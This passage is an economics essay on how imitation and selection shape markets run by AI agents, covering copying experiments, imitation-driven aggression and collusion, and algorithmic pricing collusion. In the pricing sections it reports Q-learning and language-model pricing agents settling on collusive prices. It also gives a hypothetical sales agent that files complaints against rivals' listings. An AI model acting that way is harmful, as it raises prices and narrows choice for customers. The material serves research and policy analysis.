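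A practice can spread through an industry even if it doesn't affect profits. *In search of excellence* (Strang and Macy, 2001) simulated firms that respond to disappointing results by copying their most successful peers. Innovations spread in waves even when they were worthless.

Suppose 20 of 100 firms use a sales prompt that makes no difference to profit. The top earner will be one of them 20% of the time, and when it is, struggling firms copy the prompt. If 60 firms end up with it, the next top earner will use it 60% of the time, which looks like evidence that the prompt works. But some of the new adopters will also do badly and copy something else. In Strang and Macy's simulations, these cycles were most robust when the innovation helped a little. Widespread use of a certain kind of agent is therefore weak evidence that it earns more.

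*In search of the Èlite* (Strang and Still, 2004) compared the model with reports from managers whose teams studied other companies' practices. The managers started from a problem and relied on success stories, as the model assumes. They also paid close attention to prestigious companies, so Strang and Still added this to the model.

Copying the best can still benefit a market as a whole. In *Don't follow the leader*, Livan (2019) simulated agents that tried to climb a ranking either by copying top performers or by trying actions at random. Copying raised total welfare but also increased inequality.

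### Longer records, averages and risk adjustment

Longer records help because good and bad months tend to cancel out. Over n months, the standard deviation of a risky shop's average profit is 3 divided by the square root of n. But with a hundred risky shops, the highest average among them takes a long time to fall below the safe design's.

| Length of record | Best average among the risky shops | Chance that a risky shop leads |
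|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 11.5 | almost 100% |
| 1 year | 6.2 | almost 100% |
| 5 years | 5.0 | 39% |
| 10 years | 4.7 | 1% |

Few AI agents will run unchanged for five years. Longer selection can also lower the average skill of the survivors. In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens show that this average can first rise and then fall as selection is repeated, even when skill is unrelated to risk-taking.

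Averaging over shops works much faster. After a single month, all hundred risky shops will almost certainly have an average profit below 5. A copier who compared the two averages would choose the safe design, but only if the figures included closed shops. A vendor that hosts all the agents might have these figures, though it has little reason to publish bad ones.

Risk adjustment means marking down profits that vary a lot. If a copier subtracts half the standard deviation, the best risky shop's average over a year falls from 6.2 to 4.7, and the safe design wins. The copier has to judge how large the penalty should be, and too large a penalty would rule out risky designs worth having. Some copy-trading platforms publish risk scores based on borrowing, volatility and diversification. Publishing a score may not be enough to change what people copy much, since the students in Heidelberg knew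 the odds of every asset and still moved towards D.

Rare disasters are harder to detect. Suppose a third design earns 6 in every ordinary month, but about once in 200 months it makes an error that costs 500. Its true average is about 3.5, but a shop that uses it has a 74% chance of going five years without the error. Until the error happens, the record shows a higher profit than the safe design's and no variation, so longer records and risk adjustment both make the design look good.

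If a hundred shops used this design and their errors were independent, we would expect about six errors in a year, and an average that included the failed shops would reveal the problem. But if all the agents run on the same model, one unusual event could trigger the error in every shop at once, much as trading funds that hold the same positions lose money together. A hundred clean records would then provide no more evidence about the danger than one. When a disaster typically takes longer to occur than the record covers and hits all the copies together, none of the three remedies will detect it. Someone would have to test the agent under the conditions that cause the error.

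Real copy trading shows a milder form of this pattern. Apesteguia and colleagues cite a 2014 study that found copied trades were more likely than ordinary ones to make a profit, but their losses were typically larger.

### Better options that nobody tries

All of these remedies compare designs that somebody has already used. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* models a market in which every firm lets an AI agent choose its business model, and shows how better options can remain untried. Each agent has a catalogue of perhaps trillions of possible business models and a set of theories about what each would lead to. In every period it picks the option that looks best over a limited number of future periods. It then observes the result of that option, but not what the others would have earned, and adjusts its confidence in the theories.

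The paper proves that such a market eventually comes close to a "self-confirming equilibrium", in which each agent predicts the results of its own choices almost perfectly and makes the best choice given its beliefs. Its beliefs about options it hasn't tried can still be wrong. For example, a sales agent might earn 6 with a pushy script and predict that a more candid script would earn 4. If the candid script would really earn 8, the agent won't find out, because the pushy script earns what it predicted every month.

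The model's agents have generous abilities, and one of their theories is correct, so lock-in does not depend on poor data or slow computers. The agents experiment at first and stop only when further experiments no longer seem worthwhile. Managers can restart the search by adding a new business model to the catalogue, but the more the current one earns, the less reason they have to do so. The paper assumes that only people can sense that a catalogue is incomplete, which is debatable, and it leaves open how long this will remain true. However, agents can get stuck even when the better option is already in their catalogue.

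In this model, firms learn only from their own results. Copying could help a firm escape the trap if a rival had happened to try the better option. But if most firms copy the same top earner, fewer will try anything else.

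## Does imitation make firms more aggressive or more collusive?

Unlike the lucky and unlucky shops in the examples, rivals in the same market affect each other's profits, so a firm can rank higher by lowering its rivals' profits. Whether copying makes a market more aggressive or more collusive depends mainly on which firms the copiers look at and how far back they look.

In Apesteguia and colleagues' experiment on imitation, three firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to make, at a price of 120 minus the total number of units they bring to market. In the Nash outcome, each firm brings 30 units, the price is 30, and each earns 900. If one firm raises its output to 40, the price falls to 20, and that firm earns 800 while the other two earn 600 each. It earns less than before but more than its rivals, so a rival that follows imitate-the-best will copy it. Once all three bring 40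 units, the price is zero and nobody earns anything. In the collusive outcome, each firm brings only 20 units and earns 1,200.

This happens because all the firms sell at the same price. If P is the price, c the cost of a unit and q a firm's output, then

profit of firm A − profit of firm B = (P − c) · (q of A − q of B)

When the price is above cost, the firm that sells the most earns the most, no matter how much its extra units have lowered the price. When the price is below cost, the firm that sells the least loses the least. Copying the most profitable firm therefore raises output in the first case and lowers it in the second. Output stops changing only when price equals cost, which is the competitive outcome.

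Firms that copy the leader also have trouble escaping zero profits. Suppose all three bring 40 units to market and earn nothing. If one cuts back to 30, the price rises to 10 and it earns 300, but its rivals earn 400 each. Because the firm that cut back earns the least, nobody copies it and it returns to 40.

### Spite

Biologists use "spite" to mean behaviour that harms the actor but harms others more. Bosch-Domènech and Vriend, in *Imitation of Successful Behaviour in Cournot Markets*, trace the idea to William Hamilton, who showed in 1970 that spite can help a species survive selection. Mark Schaffer applied it to firms in the late 1980s. When there are only a few firms, he pointed out, an output is evolutionarily stable if any single firm that abandons it earns less than the firms that keep to it. The competitive outcome meets this condition, but the Nash outcome does not, because the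 firm that moves to 40 units earns 800 while its rivals earn 600. Schaffer (1989) concluded that selection does not necessarily favour firms that maximise their profits.

This kind of spite works only in a small market. With three firms, the Nash price is 30, so an aggressive firm can lower the price a lot. With twenty firms, the Nash price would be below 6, and the Nash outcome would be nearly the same as the competitive one.

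Fernando Vega-Redondo turned Schaffer's test into a process in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (1997). His firms follow imitate-the-best but occasionally choose a different output by mistake. He proved that as mistakes become rarer, the market spends almost all its time at the competitive outcome. When all firms produce some other output, one mistake is enough to move the market to the competitive outcome, because a firm that switches to the competitive output immediately earns more than the others. Moving the market away from the competitive outcome takes at least two mistakes at once. If each of three firms errs in 1% of periods, at least one errs about once in 34 periods, but two err together only about once in 3,400.

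### Copying rivals and copying firms elsewhere

So far, the firms have seen only their direct rivals. A copier's reference group is the set of firms whose actions and profits it can see, and changing that group can reverse the result. For example, the same two moves look quite different if there are several separate markets with three firms each and a firm sees only firms like itself in the other markets.

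| Move by one firm | It earns | Its direct rivals earn | Firms in other markets earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 30 to 40, all others at 30 | 800 | 600 | 900 |
| From 40 to 30, all others at 40 | 300 | 400 | 0 |

A firm that compares itself with direct rivals will copy the first move and reject the second, while a firm that looks at other markets will do the opposite. Firms in other markets have not suffered from the first move or benefited from the second, so their profits show what the firm would have earned if it had not moved. Apesteguia and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of copying rules, copying direct rivals leads to the competitive outcome in the long run and copying firms in other markets leads to the Nash outcome. This difference explains why Schlag and Vega-Redondo had reached different predictions for the same kind of market, since Schlag's copiers look at people who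 face the same problem elsewhere.

If firms can see both groups, what they copy can depend on whether they compare average results or best results. The firm that cut its output from 40 to 30 earned 300, while its direct rivals see that 40 units earned 400 in their own market and nothing elsewhere. If they compare averages, 30 looks better than 40, which averaged only 200, so they may follow the cut, but if they compare best results, 40 still looks better. In the long run, firms that compare averages can settle at 30 or 36 units each, while firms that compare best results can also settle at 40.

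### What people did

The experiment with 162 participants, cited earlier as evidence on how people copy, also tested these predictions. Participants played in changing groups of three for 60 periods. The five actions stood for outputs of 20, 23, 30, 36 and 40, but participants saw only letters. For comparison, the researchers simulated players who 80% of the time copied the best action they had seen and otherwise chose at random.

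| Whose results participants saw | Average output | Simulated copiers |
|---|---|---|
| Their own group | 32.96 | 37.7 |
| Both | 31.71 | 33.63 |
| The same position in other groups | 30.32 | 30.3 |

The order is as predicted, and the differences are statistically significant. They are also large enough for a customer to notice, since the average price was about 21 when participants saw their own group and 29 when they saw the others. But the output of participants who saw their rivals rose less than a third of the way from 30 to 40. The last row is also weaker support for the Nash prediction than it looks, because someone who chose letters at random would average an output of 29.8.

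In the first condition, about two thirds of choices repeated an action the participant had just seen, and nearly nine in ten of those repeated the most profitable one. Participants copied the best action more often when they saw direct rivals than when they saw people in other groups. This surprised the researchers, because a rival might have a different payoff rule, and people in the same position in other groups were safer to copy. A few participants worked out what was going on. One wrote afterwards, "I attempted to reach AAA but my co-players liked to play E", where A was the collusive output and E the competitive one.

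Bosch-Domènech and Vriend found much less imitation. Their 126 students in Barcelona ran firms in markets of two or three for 22 periods. Some had a convenient profit table and unlimited time. Others had a minute per decision and confusing information, but the screen marked the most profitable firm's output with asterisks. If people copy when they struggle to work out what to do, the second group should have moved towards the competitive output of 30 units per firm. In the two-firm markets, average output in the last two periods was 18 with the table and 22 to 23 without it, against a Nash output of 20. In the three-firm markets, it was 24 with the table and 24 to 26 without it, against a Nash output of 22. Output did not trend towards 30. Confused players mostly chose a wider range of outputs.

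The two experiments differ in what participants knew. The students in Barcelona knew that they were firms choosing quantities and, even in the hardest version, that the price depended on total output. They may have realised that copying the biggest seller would hurt them. Apesteguia and colleagues' participants knew only that their payoff depended on the letters three people chose. Owners of sales agents presumably know that flooding a market lowers the price, so they may be more like the Barcelona students. That knowledge offers no protection if a program does the copying, as in the simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues, because no person is there to reconsider.

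Bosch-Domènech and Vriend also ran a session with the convenient table and paid only the more profitable firm in each pair. Every player chose the competitive output in the last two periods. Paying players by rank made aggression the sensible choice, so they had no need to copy anyone.

### One firm with lower costs

The theory assumes that all firms have the same costs. In a later paper, *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (2007), Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues showed that even a tiny difference in fixed costs can overturn Vega-Redondo's result. Suppose three firms each bring 40 units, but one of them receives a fixed bonus of 50. If that firm cuts its output to 39, the price rises to 1. It earns 39 plus the bonus, or 89, while the others earn 40 each. They copy the cut, although the bonus would have put that firm ahead without it. The favoured firm can lead the market away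 from the competitive outcome in small steps like this, and if the steps are small enough, any output level shared by all the firms can occur in the long run. Simulations over 60 periods predicted that such a bonus would raise profits by more than 35%, not counting the bonus itself.

The researchers then tested the bonus with 45 students in London, and it made no difference. Average output was 34.1 without the bonus and 34.7 with it. In both cases, the most common choice was 40 and profits were about 40% below the Nash level. The link between seeing rivals' profits and competing hard seems more robust than the theory behind it, at least among people who know as little about their market as these students did.

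### Two ways for copying and selection to produce collusion

Selection can also make firms more collusive. *Keeping up with the Joneses* (Dixon, 2000) models an economy of many separate markets with two firms each. Investors expect every firm to earn at least the economy's average profit. A firm that does so keeps its strategy, and one that falls short tries another. Dixon proves that if one market becomes collusive, practically all of them eventually will.

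The two-firm example from the first section shows why. Each firm earned $1,800 in the collusive outcome and $1,600 in the Nash outcome. If half the markets are in each state, the average is $1,700. The firms in the Nash markets earn less than that and start to experiment, while the collusive firms carry on as before. Whenever an experimenting pair reaches the collusive outcome, it stays there, which raises the average and puts more pressure on everyone else. Cheating doesn't last, because although a firm that raises its output earns more at first, its partner falls below the average and has to experiment, which sooner or later reduces the cheater's profit too.

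Dixon's firms look beyond their own market, as do the copiers who ended up at the Nash outcome, but they use the information differently. Suppose the firms in the three-firm market collude by producing 20 units each, and each earns 1,200. A firm that raises its output to 30 earns 1,500 and leaves its rivals with 1,000 each. If firms in other markets copy this move, collusion breaks down everywhere. In Dixon's model, firms don't need to copy this move, and the rivals' poor results set off a search that ends only when both firms in a market are earning enough.

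The result depends on all markets being identical, each market having two firms, and every strategy having some chance of being tried. If one firm in each pair has higher costs, it can never earn the average profit even when both collude, so it keeps experimenting and disrupts the collusion unless its investors accept less. If firms aimed for the highest profit any firm had ever made instead of the average, they could not all be satisfied, and collusion would not become stable. The search can also take a long time, since two firms that each pick at random from 21 possible outputs choose the one collusive pair about once in 441 tries.

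*Learning to collude* (Dixon, Sbriglia and Somma, 2006) tested the idea on students in York, who chose between six trading strategies and then saw their own profit and the average. Average profit ended close to the collusive level in six of ten sessions, near the Nash level in two, and between those levels in two. However, the students whose behaviour best fitted Dixon's rule were not especially likely to end up with collusive strategies. The experiment also made collusion easier than it would be in a real market, because one strategy was to match the other firm's output, and the researchers assigned collusive profits to any two firms that both chose it.

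The second route to collusion is memory. *Cooperation through Imitation* (Bergin and Bernhardt, 2006) studies firms that copy the action with the highest average profit over all the periods they can remember. In the paper's example, two firms earn 6 each if both collude and 4 each if both choose the Nash output. If only one colludes, it earns 3 and the other earns 7. Suppose both have colluded for a long time and one of them tries the Nash output. It earns 7, so the other copies it, and in the next period both earn 4. The Nash output now has an average profit of 5.5. If the firms remember ten periods of collusion, nine at 6 and one at 3, collusion has an average of 5.7, and both go back to it. Firms that remembered only the last period would stay at the Nash output, because they would not remember what collusion had earned.

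Firms in this example need to remember at least 14 periods for collusion to be the only long-run outcome. Bergin and Bernhardt find that if firms remember only two periods, output usually ends up between the collusive and competitive levels. The outcome also depends on how firms use what they remember. If they judge each action by the best result it ever had, the competitive outcome returns, because an aggressive move looks best in the period before the others copy it.

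The long run can be very long here. The firms move from the Nash outcome to collusion only if both try the collusive output in the same period, because a firm that tries it alone earns only 3. If each firm experiments in 1% of periods and picks one of two alternatives at random, both will try the collusive output at once about every 40,000 periods, whereas a vendor that supplied both firms could switch them to it with one update.

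For deployers, this complicates the advice to use long records, because a market in which all the firms use them may become more collusive.

### After 1,200 periods

Most experiments on copying in markets lasted about 50 periods. Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013), in *From Imitation to Collusion*, ran one for 1,200 periods. They shortened each period to four seconds and gave 72 students in California a screen that showed every firm's output and profit in their market. The students did not know how their profits came about. They played in groups of two or three and changed partners every 400 periods.

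| | Two firms: output per firm | Three firms: output per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive outcome | 6 | 4 |
| Nash outcome | 3 | 2.67 |
| Collusive outcome | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Median, periods 1–50 | 4.54 | 3.46 |
| Median, periods 401–800 | 0.57 | 2.74 |
| Median, periods 801–1,200 | 0.28 | 2.08 |

Markets with two firms and markets with three both became very competitive within 50 periods, as in the earlier experiments. Then output began to fall. With two firms, it fell past the Nash level without stopping and came close to the fully collusive level. With three firms, it fell more slowly and less far.

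In the first 50 periods, the students moved towards the largest output in their market, which belonged to the most profitable firm. By the last 50, they mostly moved towards the average output of their rivals. This change removes the reward for aggression, because if the others quickly match whatever a firm does, a firm that raises its output gains for only a few seconds before everyone is worse off. If it cuts its output, the others soon cut theirs too. The students also tended to keep changing output in the same direction if their profits had risen and to reverse if profits had fallen, which helped them gradually reduce output together.

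They managed this without understanding the market. In a paid quiz at the end, 24 of them had to say whether a firm could gain by producing more than the Nash output while its rivals kept to that output. The correct answer is no, and all 24 got it wrong.

*From Imitation to Collusion* (Oechssler, Roomets and Roth, 2015) repeated the experiment with a more usual demand curve and with markets of two and four firms. The two-firm markets again moved towards collusion, but only three of the six sustained it, and the others settled near the Nash outcome. With four firms, output fell for about 600 periods and then stopped falling while still above the Nash level. One of these markets came close to collusion around period 800 and then drifted back. There were only six markets of each size, but the pattern agrees with many shorter experiments in which four firms did not collude when they could not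 communicate.

The number of rounds seems to matter here, not the hours spent thinking. Fifty periods took the Californian students about three minutes and participants in earlier studies more than an hour, yet they behaved much alike. For AI agents, the outcome may therefore depend on whether the agents or their owners are doing the learning. An agent that changes its prices every minute goes through 1,200 rounds in 20 hours, while owners who compare their agents once a month would need a century. Some learning algorithms do end up colluding, so a market could contain agents that have had enough rounds to learn to collude, while their owners are still copying whoever did best last month.

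### When firms also choose how to learn

In each of these models, all firms choose in the same way. Schipper (2002), in *Imitators and Optimizers in Cournot Oligopoly*, mixed imitators, which follow imitate-the-best, with optimisers, which choose the output that would have earned them the most given what the others did, in one market. He found that the imitators earn more, although he had hoped to prove Milton Friedman's claim that selection favours firms that act as if they maximised profit.

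In the market with three firms, suppose two imitators bring 40 units each. The optimiser's best response is to bring 20. The price is then 20, so the optimiser earns 400 and each imitator earns 800. The imitators earn more because they keep their output high and the optimiser limits its own in response. This arrangement can last because the optimiser has no better choice and the imitators see no one more successful than themselves.

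*Evolving Rules* (Ding, Weidenholzer and Zhang, 2025) shows that imitation need not take over when firms can choose between the two rules, although Schipper thought it would. In the paper's model, firms occasionally reconsider their learning rule and may switch to the one with the best average record. Suppose all three firms are imitators that have long brought 40 units each to market and earned nothing. One becomes an optimiser by mistake, brings 20 to market and earns 400. The other two earn 800 each in that period, but the average record of imitation still consists almost entirely of zeros. Optimising therefore has the better average record, and the other firms may adopt it.

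Eventually, all the firms use the same rule. If mistakes about rules are rarer than mistakes about output, in the long run either everyone optimises at the Nash output or everyone imitates at the competitive output. If both kinds of mistake are equally common, imitators can also settle on a range of other outputs, sometimes including the collusive one. Ding and colleagues' result weakens any general claim that imitation must produce aggression. But the firms in their model switch rules based on long records. If firms judged a rule by the last period alone, the imitators' 800 would beat the optimiser's 400.

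### What a dashboard would select for

Most deployers will see their agents' results on a dashboard or in a vendor's ranking, and its design determines what they compare those results with. Suppose an owner's agent raises output from 30 units to 40. If the dashboard ranks the owner among direct rivals, the agent has moved from a three-way tie to first place. If it shows similar firms in other cities, the agent's profit is 11% below theirs. If it shows the owner's own history, profit has fallen 11% since last month. The first comparison would give the owner a reason to keep the agent and rivals a reason to copy it, while the other two would give them reasons not to.

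Rankings of direct rivals are probably common, because they are easy to understand and firms care about their competitors. Schipper notes that part of executives' pay often depends on whether the firm's shares beat an index. A manager with such a contract has a reason to prefer the agent that earns 800 while rivals earn 600, even after seeing all three displays.

A company that runs agents in many separate markets might do something closer to Dixon's model. It could require each agent to earn at least the company-wide average profit and change the settings of those that fall short. In markets with two sellers, this policy could push prices up if the rival sellers faced similar pressure. Nobody in the company would need to intend collusion or know which settings produced it. Experiments suggest that collusion is much less likely with four or more sellers.

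Customers gain when aggression takes the form of low prices, at least until firms start to fail. But a profit ranking rewards any way of getting ahead. Suppose three firms start out earning 900 each, and one firm's agent spends 100 on complaints to a marketplace about its two rivals' listings, costing each rival 300 in lost sales. The firms again earn 800, 600 and 600, and the agent again ranks first. This time, customers get no lower price and have fewer listings to choose from.

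## Do pricing algorithms that collude win out over those that compete?

Firms that let software set their prices can end up with collusive prices without intending to. But evidence that two particular algorithms collude does not show that firms would keep using them. If a rival can install a program that profits from the high prices without helping to maintain them, the colluding design may lose out. Which designs spread therefore depends on how much a firm would gain by switching.

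### How learning programs came to punish price cuts

Much of the research on algorithmic collusion uses Q-learning, a method from the 1980s in which a program learns by trial and error. In the best-known simulation, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two Q-learning programs set prices for competing products. Each program kept a table that estimated what every price was worth in every situation. It could choose from 15 prices, and the situation was the pair of prices from the period before, so the table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After each period, the program updated the entry it had just used:

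new value = (1 − α) · old value + α · (profit + δ · best value in the next situation)

In the main experiment, the learning rate α was 0.15 and δ, the weight on the future, was 0.95. Suppose an entry is 5.0, the price earns 0.3, and the best entry in the resulting situation is 5.2. The bracket is then 0.3 + 0.95 × 5.2 = 5.24, and the entry rises to about 5.04. Because the bracket includes the best entry in the resulting situation, a price cut that earns a lot today can get a low value if it leads to a situation with poor profits.

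Both programs began by choosing prices at random, but did so only about 14% of the time after 500,000 periods and 2% after a million. They settled on prices well above the Nash level. On a scale where 0% is the Nash profit and 100% is the collusive profit, profits reached 85% with two programs, 64% with three and 56% with four.

To find out what kept prices up, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program then cut its own price, by about 13% if both had been charging 1.78. Prices climbed back gradually, usually within five to seven periods. More than 95% of the forced cuts lost money for the program that made them. The programs could respond this way because their tables had separate entries for periods that followed a cut. Without that memory, or with no weight on future profits, they priced close to the Nash level.

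The pricing programs learned slowly. With mid-range settings they took 850,000 periods to settle, which is 97 years if prices change every hour and 19 months if they change every minute, although prices began to rise much earlier. What they learned also depended on their partner. When the researchers paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20% and took tens of thousands of periods to recover. A firm that copies a successful colluding program therefore doesn't earn the same profits straight away.

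Later work disputes how general the result is. The 2025 review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* cites a finding that Q-learning programs don't collude if they keep trying enough random prices, and notes that there is little evidence that firms use Q-learning widely. In *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), lasting high prices were rare among a simpler family of learning programs and appeared mainly when a few sellers used identical ones. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes firms using Q-learning that keep prices high because they never learn what undercutting would earn.

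That last explanation would make collusion much easier to break. If prices are high only because both programs have failed to find a more profitable strategy, a firm can profit by installing a program that finds it, but not if a price cut sets off a costly punishment. Calvano and colleagues similarly argue that firms would quickly drop algorithms that are bad at maximising profit.

### Language models need no training period

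A firm can give a general-purpose language model a short prompt and have it set prices the same day. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found that such agents reached prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude, and that the wording of the prompt affected how high prices went. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) points out that these agents don't need the long training that made Q-learning an unlikely choice for real firms.

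In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) had two GPT-5.2 agents compete for 30 periods in each of four simulated markets, giving both the same extra instructions. Another model read the records and rewrote these instructions three times to raise the agents' total profit. Tian forbade it to mention specific prices or to turn the prompt into a secret channel between the agents.

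The agents priced above the Nash level even before the first rewrite of their instructions, and their total profit did not change significantly afterwards. But prices became steadier, and after the third rewrite each agent's profit was significantly closer to what it would earn under full collusion. The second version of the instructions told the agents to "ratchet" their prices upward when competitors' prices drifted up. The steadier pricing carried over to four new markets.

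Because both agents always had the same prompt, the experiment could not show whether a firm would do better with a different one. The final prompt advises each agent to price somewhat below the leading seller, which two agents cannot both do. A rival whose prompt applied this advice more aggressively might end the collusion.

### What a firm gains by switching

Economists study this choice as a game in which each firm picks an algorithm, which then sets its prices. The two firms from the first section each earn $1,800 per period when they collude and $1,600 in the Nash outcome. Suppose each firm can choose one of three programs for the next 100 periods. A trusting program always produces the collusive output of 30 units. A punisher also produces 30, but switches permanently to the Nash output of 40 once the other firm produces more than 30. An opportunist produces whatever earns the most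 in the current period.

| Average profit per period | Against a trusting program | Against a punisher | Against an opportunist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trusting program earns | $1,800 | $1,800 | $1,350 |
| A punisher earns | $1,800 | $1,800 | $1,598 |
| An opportunist earns | $2,025 | $1,604 | $1,600 |

Two trusting programs are not a stable pair, because either firm could gain $225 a period by installing an opportunist. Two punishers are stable, because a firm that replaced its punisher with an opportunist would gain $225 in the first period but lose $200 in each of the other 99. Two opportunists are also stable, since a firm that switched to a punisher would earn slightly less.

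If firms meet at random in many such markets and copy whatever earns the most on average, punishers can spread among opportunists once they make up a little over 1% of programs. However, without opportunists, trusting programs earn exactly as much as punishers, so the trusting share can rise by chance. Once that share passes about 47%, an opportunist earns more than either type.

A punisher never earns more than its direct rival in any of these pairings, and against an opportunist it earns $6.75 less per period. A firm that compares profits only with its direct rival would therefore never have a reason to copy a punisher. Punishers can spread through copying only if firms also look at other markets.

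A punishment must also last long enough. Permanent punishment is impractical when programs sometimes test new prices, because a single test would end the collusion for good. The algorithm in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) returns to the collusive price after one round in which both firms play the Nash outcome. If a punisher in the example did this, an opportunist could alternate between earning $2,025 and $1,600, averaging $1,812.50, slightly more than it would earn by colluding. If the punishment lasted two rounds, the opportunist would average only $1,742.

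### Do stable pairs collude?

In *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) simulated two designers who each choose three settings for a Q-learning pricing program: how fast it learns, how often it tries random prices and how much weight it gives the future. Ten values for each setting make 1,000 designs and a million pairs, and every pair played 40,000 rounds. In the only stable pair, both designers choose the same settings, and prices are erratic and only slightly above the competitive level. The highly collusive pairs all combine different settings, and in each of them at least one designer could earn more by changing their own. Carissimo and colleagues conclude that strong collusion requires someone to choose both firms' settings together.

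Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, studied firms that choose among pricing programs that have already finished training and decide how quickly each should adapt to a new opponent. They sorted the programs by how well they cooperated with their training partner and how well they performed against an opponent playing its best response. When the firms had equal costs, every type of program tested, including language models, had at least one stable combination of choices with collusive results. Unequal costs or a shorter period of play greatly reduced collusion among Q-learning programs.

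The difference probably comes partly from how the studies treat training costs. Carissimo and colleagues count the profits a program earns while it is still learning, while Luo and colleagues treat training as free. According to *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), den Boer and colleagues argued that firms may not choose Q-learning if rivals can exploit it during training. This objection applies less to language models, which are already trained when firms adopt them. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, language-model agents that had colluded more before the game tended to return to collusion even after an opponent had exploited them. Still, a market may never reach a stable collusive combination, even if one exists, because competitive combinations may be stable too.

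### High prices without threats

Prices can also stay high when neither program punishes anything. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) study a market in which one firm installs a "no-regret" learning program. Over time, such a program earns on average at least about as much as the best single price would have earned against its rival's actual prices. The other firm then chooses its own program.

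Suppose one customer arrives each period and buys from the cheaper seller at any price up to $100. Prices are in whole dollars and the product costs nothing to make, so ordinary competition drives the price down to $2 or less. Firm A installs a no-regret program. Firm B ignores what A does and picks between $100 and $49 at random, with equal odds. If A charges $99, it sells half the time and earns $49.50 on average. If it charges $48, it always sells and earns $48. A's program therefore learns to charge $99. B then sells only when it charges $49, so it earns $24.50 on average, and customers pay an average of $74.

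B's program cannot threaten A, because it doesn't react to anything. B could earn $98 for a while by always charging $98, but A's program would soon learn to undercut that price. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that, for a stricter class of learning programs, B can choose a mix of prices that leaves neither firm able to gain by switching programs. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) replies that a regulator who tested both programs would catch B's, because B could have earned more against the prices A actually charged.

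Imitation could destroy this arrangement. In the example, A earns about twice as much as B, so B has a reason to copy A's program. But when both firms use a learning program of the stricter kind, prices fall to the competitive level and almost all the profit disappears. If B used its most profitable mix, each firm would earn about $37 and B would no longer be tempted to copy A, but B would have to find that mix first.

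### Fast and slow programs

Another stable pair is a fast program and a slow one. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected hourly prices for allergy drugs at five large American online retailers over about 18 months. Two retailers could change prices within the hour, one updated them daily, and two updated them only early on Sunday mornings. In the three days after one of the weekly retailers changed a price, the two fast ones changed their prices for the same product 13% and 34% more often than usual. For identical products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

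In their model, a difference in pricing speed can raise everyone's prices. A slow firm knows its fast rival will respond to any price it posts, so it gains little from a low price and posts a higher one. The fast firm then slightly undercuts that price. In the paper's numerical example, firms with equal speed compete as usual and earn 1 each.

| | Against a slow firm | Against a fast firm |
|---|---|---|
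| A slow firm earns | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| A fast firm earns | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Each firm does best when its speed differs from its rival's. A slow firm with a fast rival earns less than the rival but should stay slow, because if it copied the rival, both would earn 1. When firms copy across many such markets and meet at random, the share using the fast design settles at about 72%, much as the share of hard bargainers in the second section settled at 62.5%.

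Two fast firms can still keep prices high if each commits to a formula. Suppose both charge 1 plus a third of the other's price. They end up at 1.50, the collusive price, and earn 1.50 each. If one charged 1.20 instead, the other would charge 1.40, and the first firm's profit would fall to 1.44.

Brown and MacKay estimate that differences in pricing technology raised average prices at the five retailers by 5% and profits by 10%. The estimate relies on their model. They found that shipping and distribution costs were not the main reason for the price gaps between retailers, but retailers that update prices slowly might also charge more because their customers are less sensitive to price.

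### Petrol stations in Germany

The strongest field evidence comes from German petrol stations, which gained wide access to pricing software in 2017. No public record showed which stations had adopted it, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for sudden, lasting shifts in signs of automated pricing, such as how often a station changed its prices. Most of these shifts occurred around the time the software became widely available.

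Stations that adopted pricing algorithms may have differed from other stations in ways that also affected their margins. So the researchers used decisions at brand headquarters to predict which stations would adopt, because a decision for a whole brand is less likely to depend on conditions at any one station.

In a 2020 working paper, Assad and colleagues estimated that adopting pricing software raised petrol stations' margins by 9%, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two stations, the average margin did not change when one adopted the software, but rose by 28% when both did. If a station's margin is 8 cents a litre, a 28% increase adds a little over 2 cents.

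The software seems to have raised margins by weakening competition. If it had done so by predicting demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too, and they didn't. A lone adopter that raises its price will lose customers if its rival doesn't follow. When both stations have software, each can respond quickly to the other's price changes, which makes a price cut less rewarding. Brown and MacKay note that the pattern fits either collusion or two programs that each follow a fixed pricing formula.

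These results suggest that the software would spread slowly if each station waited to see higher margins before adopting. The first station to adopt in a two-station market has little to gain, while the second can raise the average margin by adopting. Open agents faced the same problem in a mostly closed market. A brand can avoid this problem by installing the software at hundreds of stations at once. Stations may also adopt the software to save work.

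The study compares stations with and without pricing software, so it cannot show whether colluding programs do better than competing ones. The researchers could not see which algorithm a station used or whether its owner had considered an aggressive alternative. They also could not tell from an average margin for two stations how each one did, and a station's profit depends on its sales and the cost of the software as well as its margin. The researchers know of no direct evidence that any software company or petrol brand behaved anticompetitively.

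### When rivals share a vendor

Two stations on the same street may buy their pricing software from the same company. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023), Clark and Ershov, who also worked on the German study, discuss the worry that such a vendor could act as a hub through which competing firms collude.

A shared vendor can choose both firms' programs. It could give both firms the formula that leads to a price of 1.50, or assign them the different settings of a highly collusive pair in Carissimo and colleagues' simulation. Firms that chose separately would not keep those settings, and firms that copied each other would not end up with them. Carissimo and colleagues see the same conflict of interest in online platforms that supply pricing programs to their own sellers.

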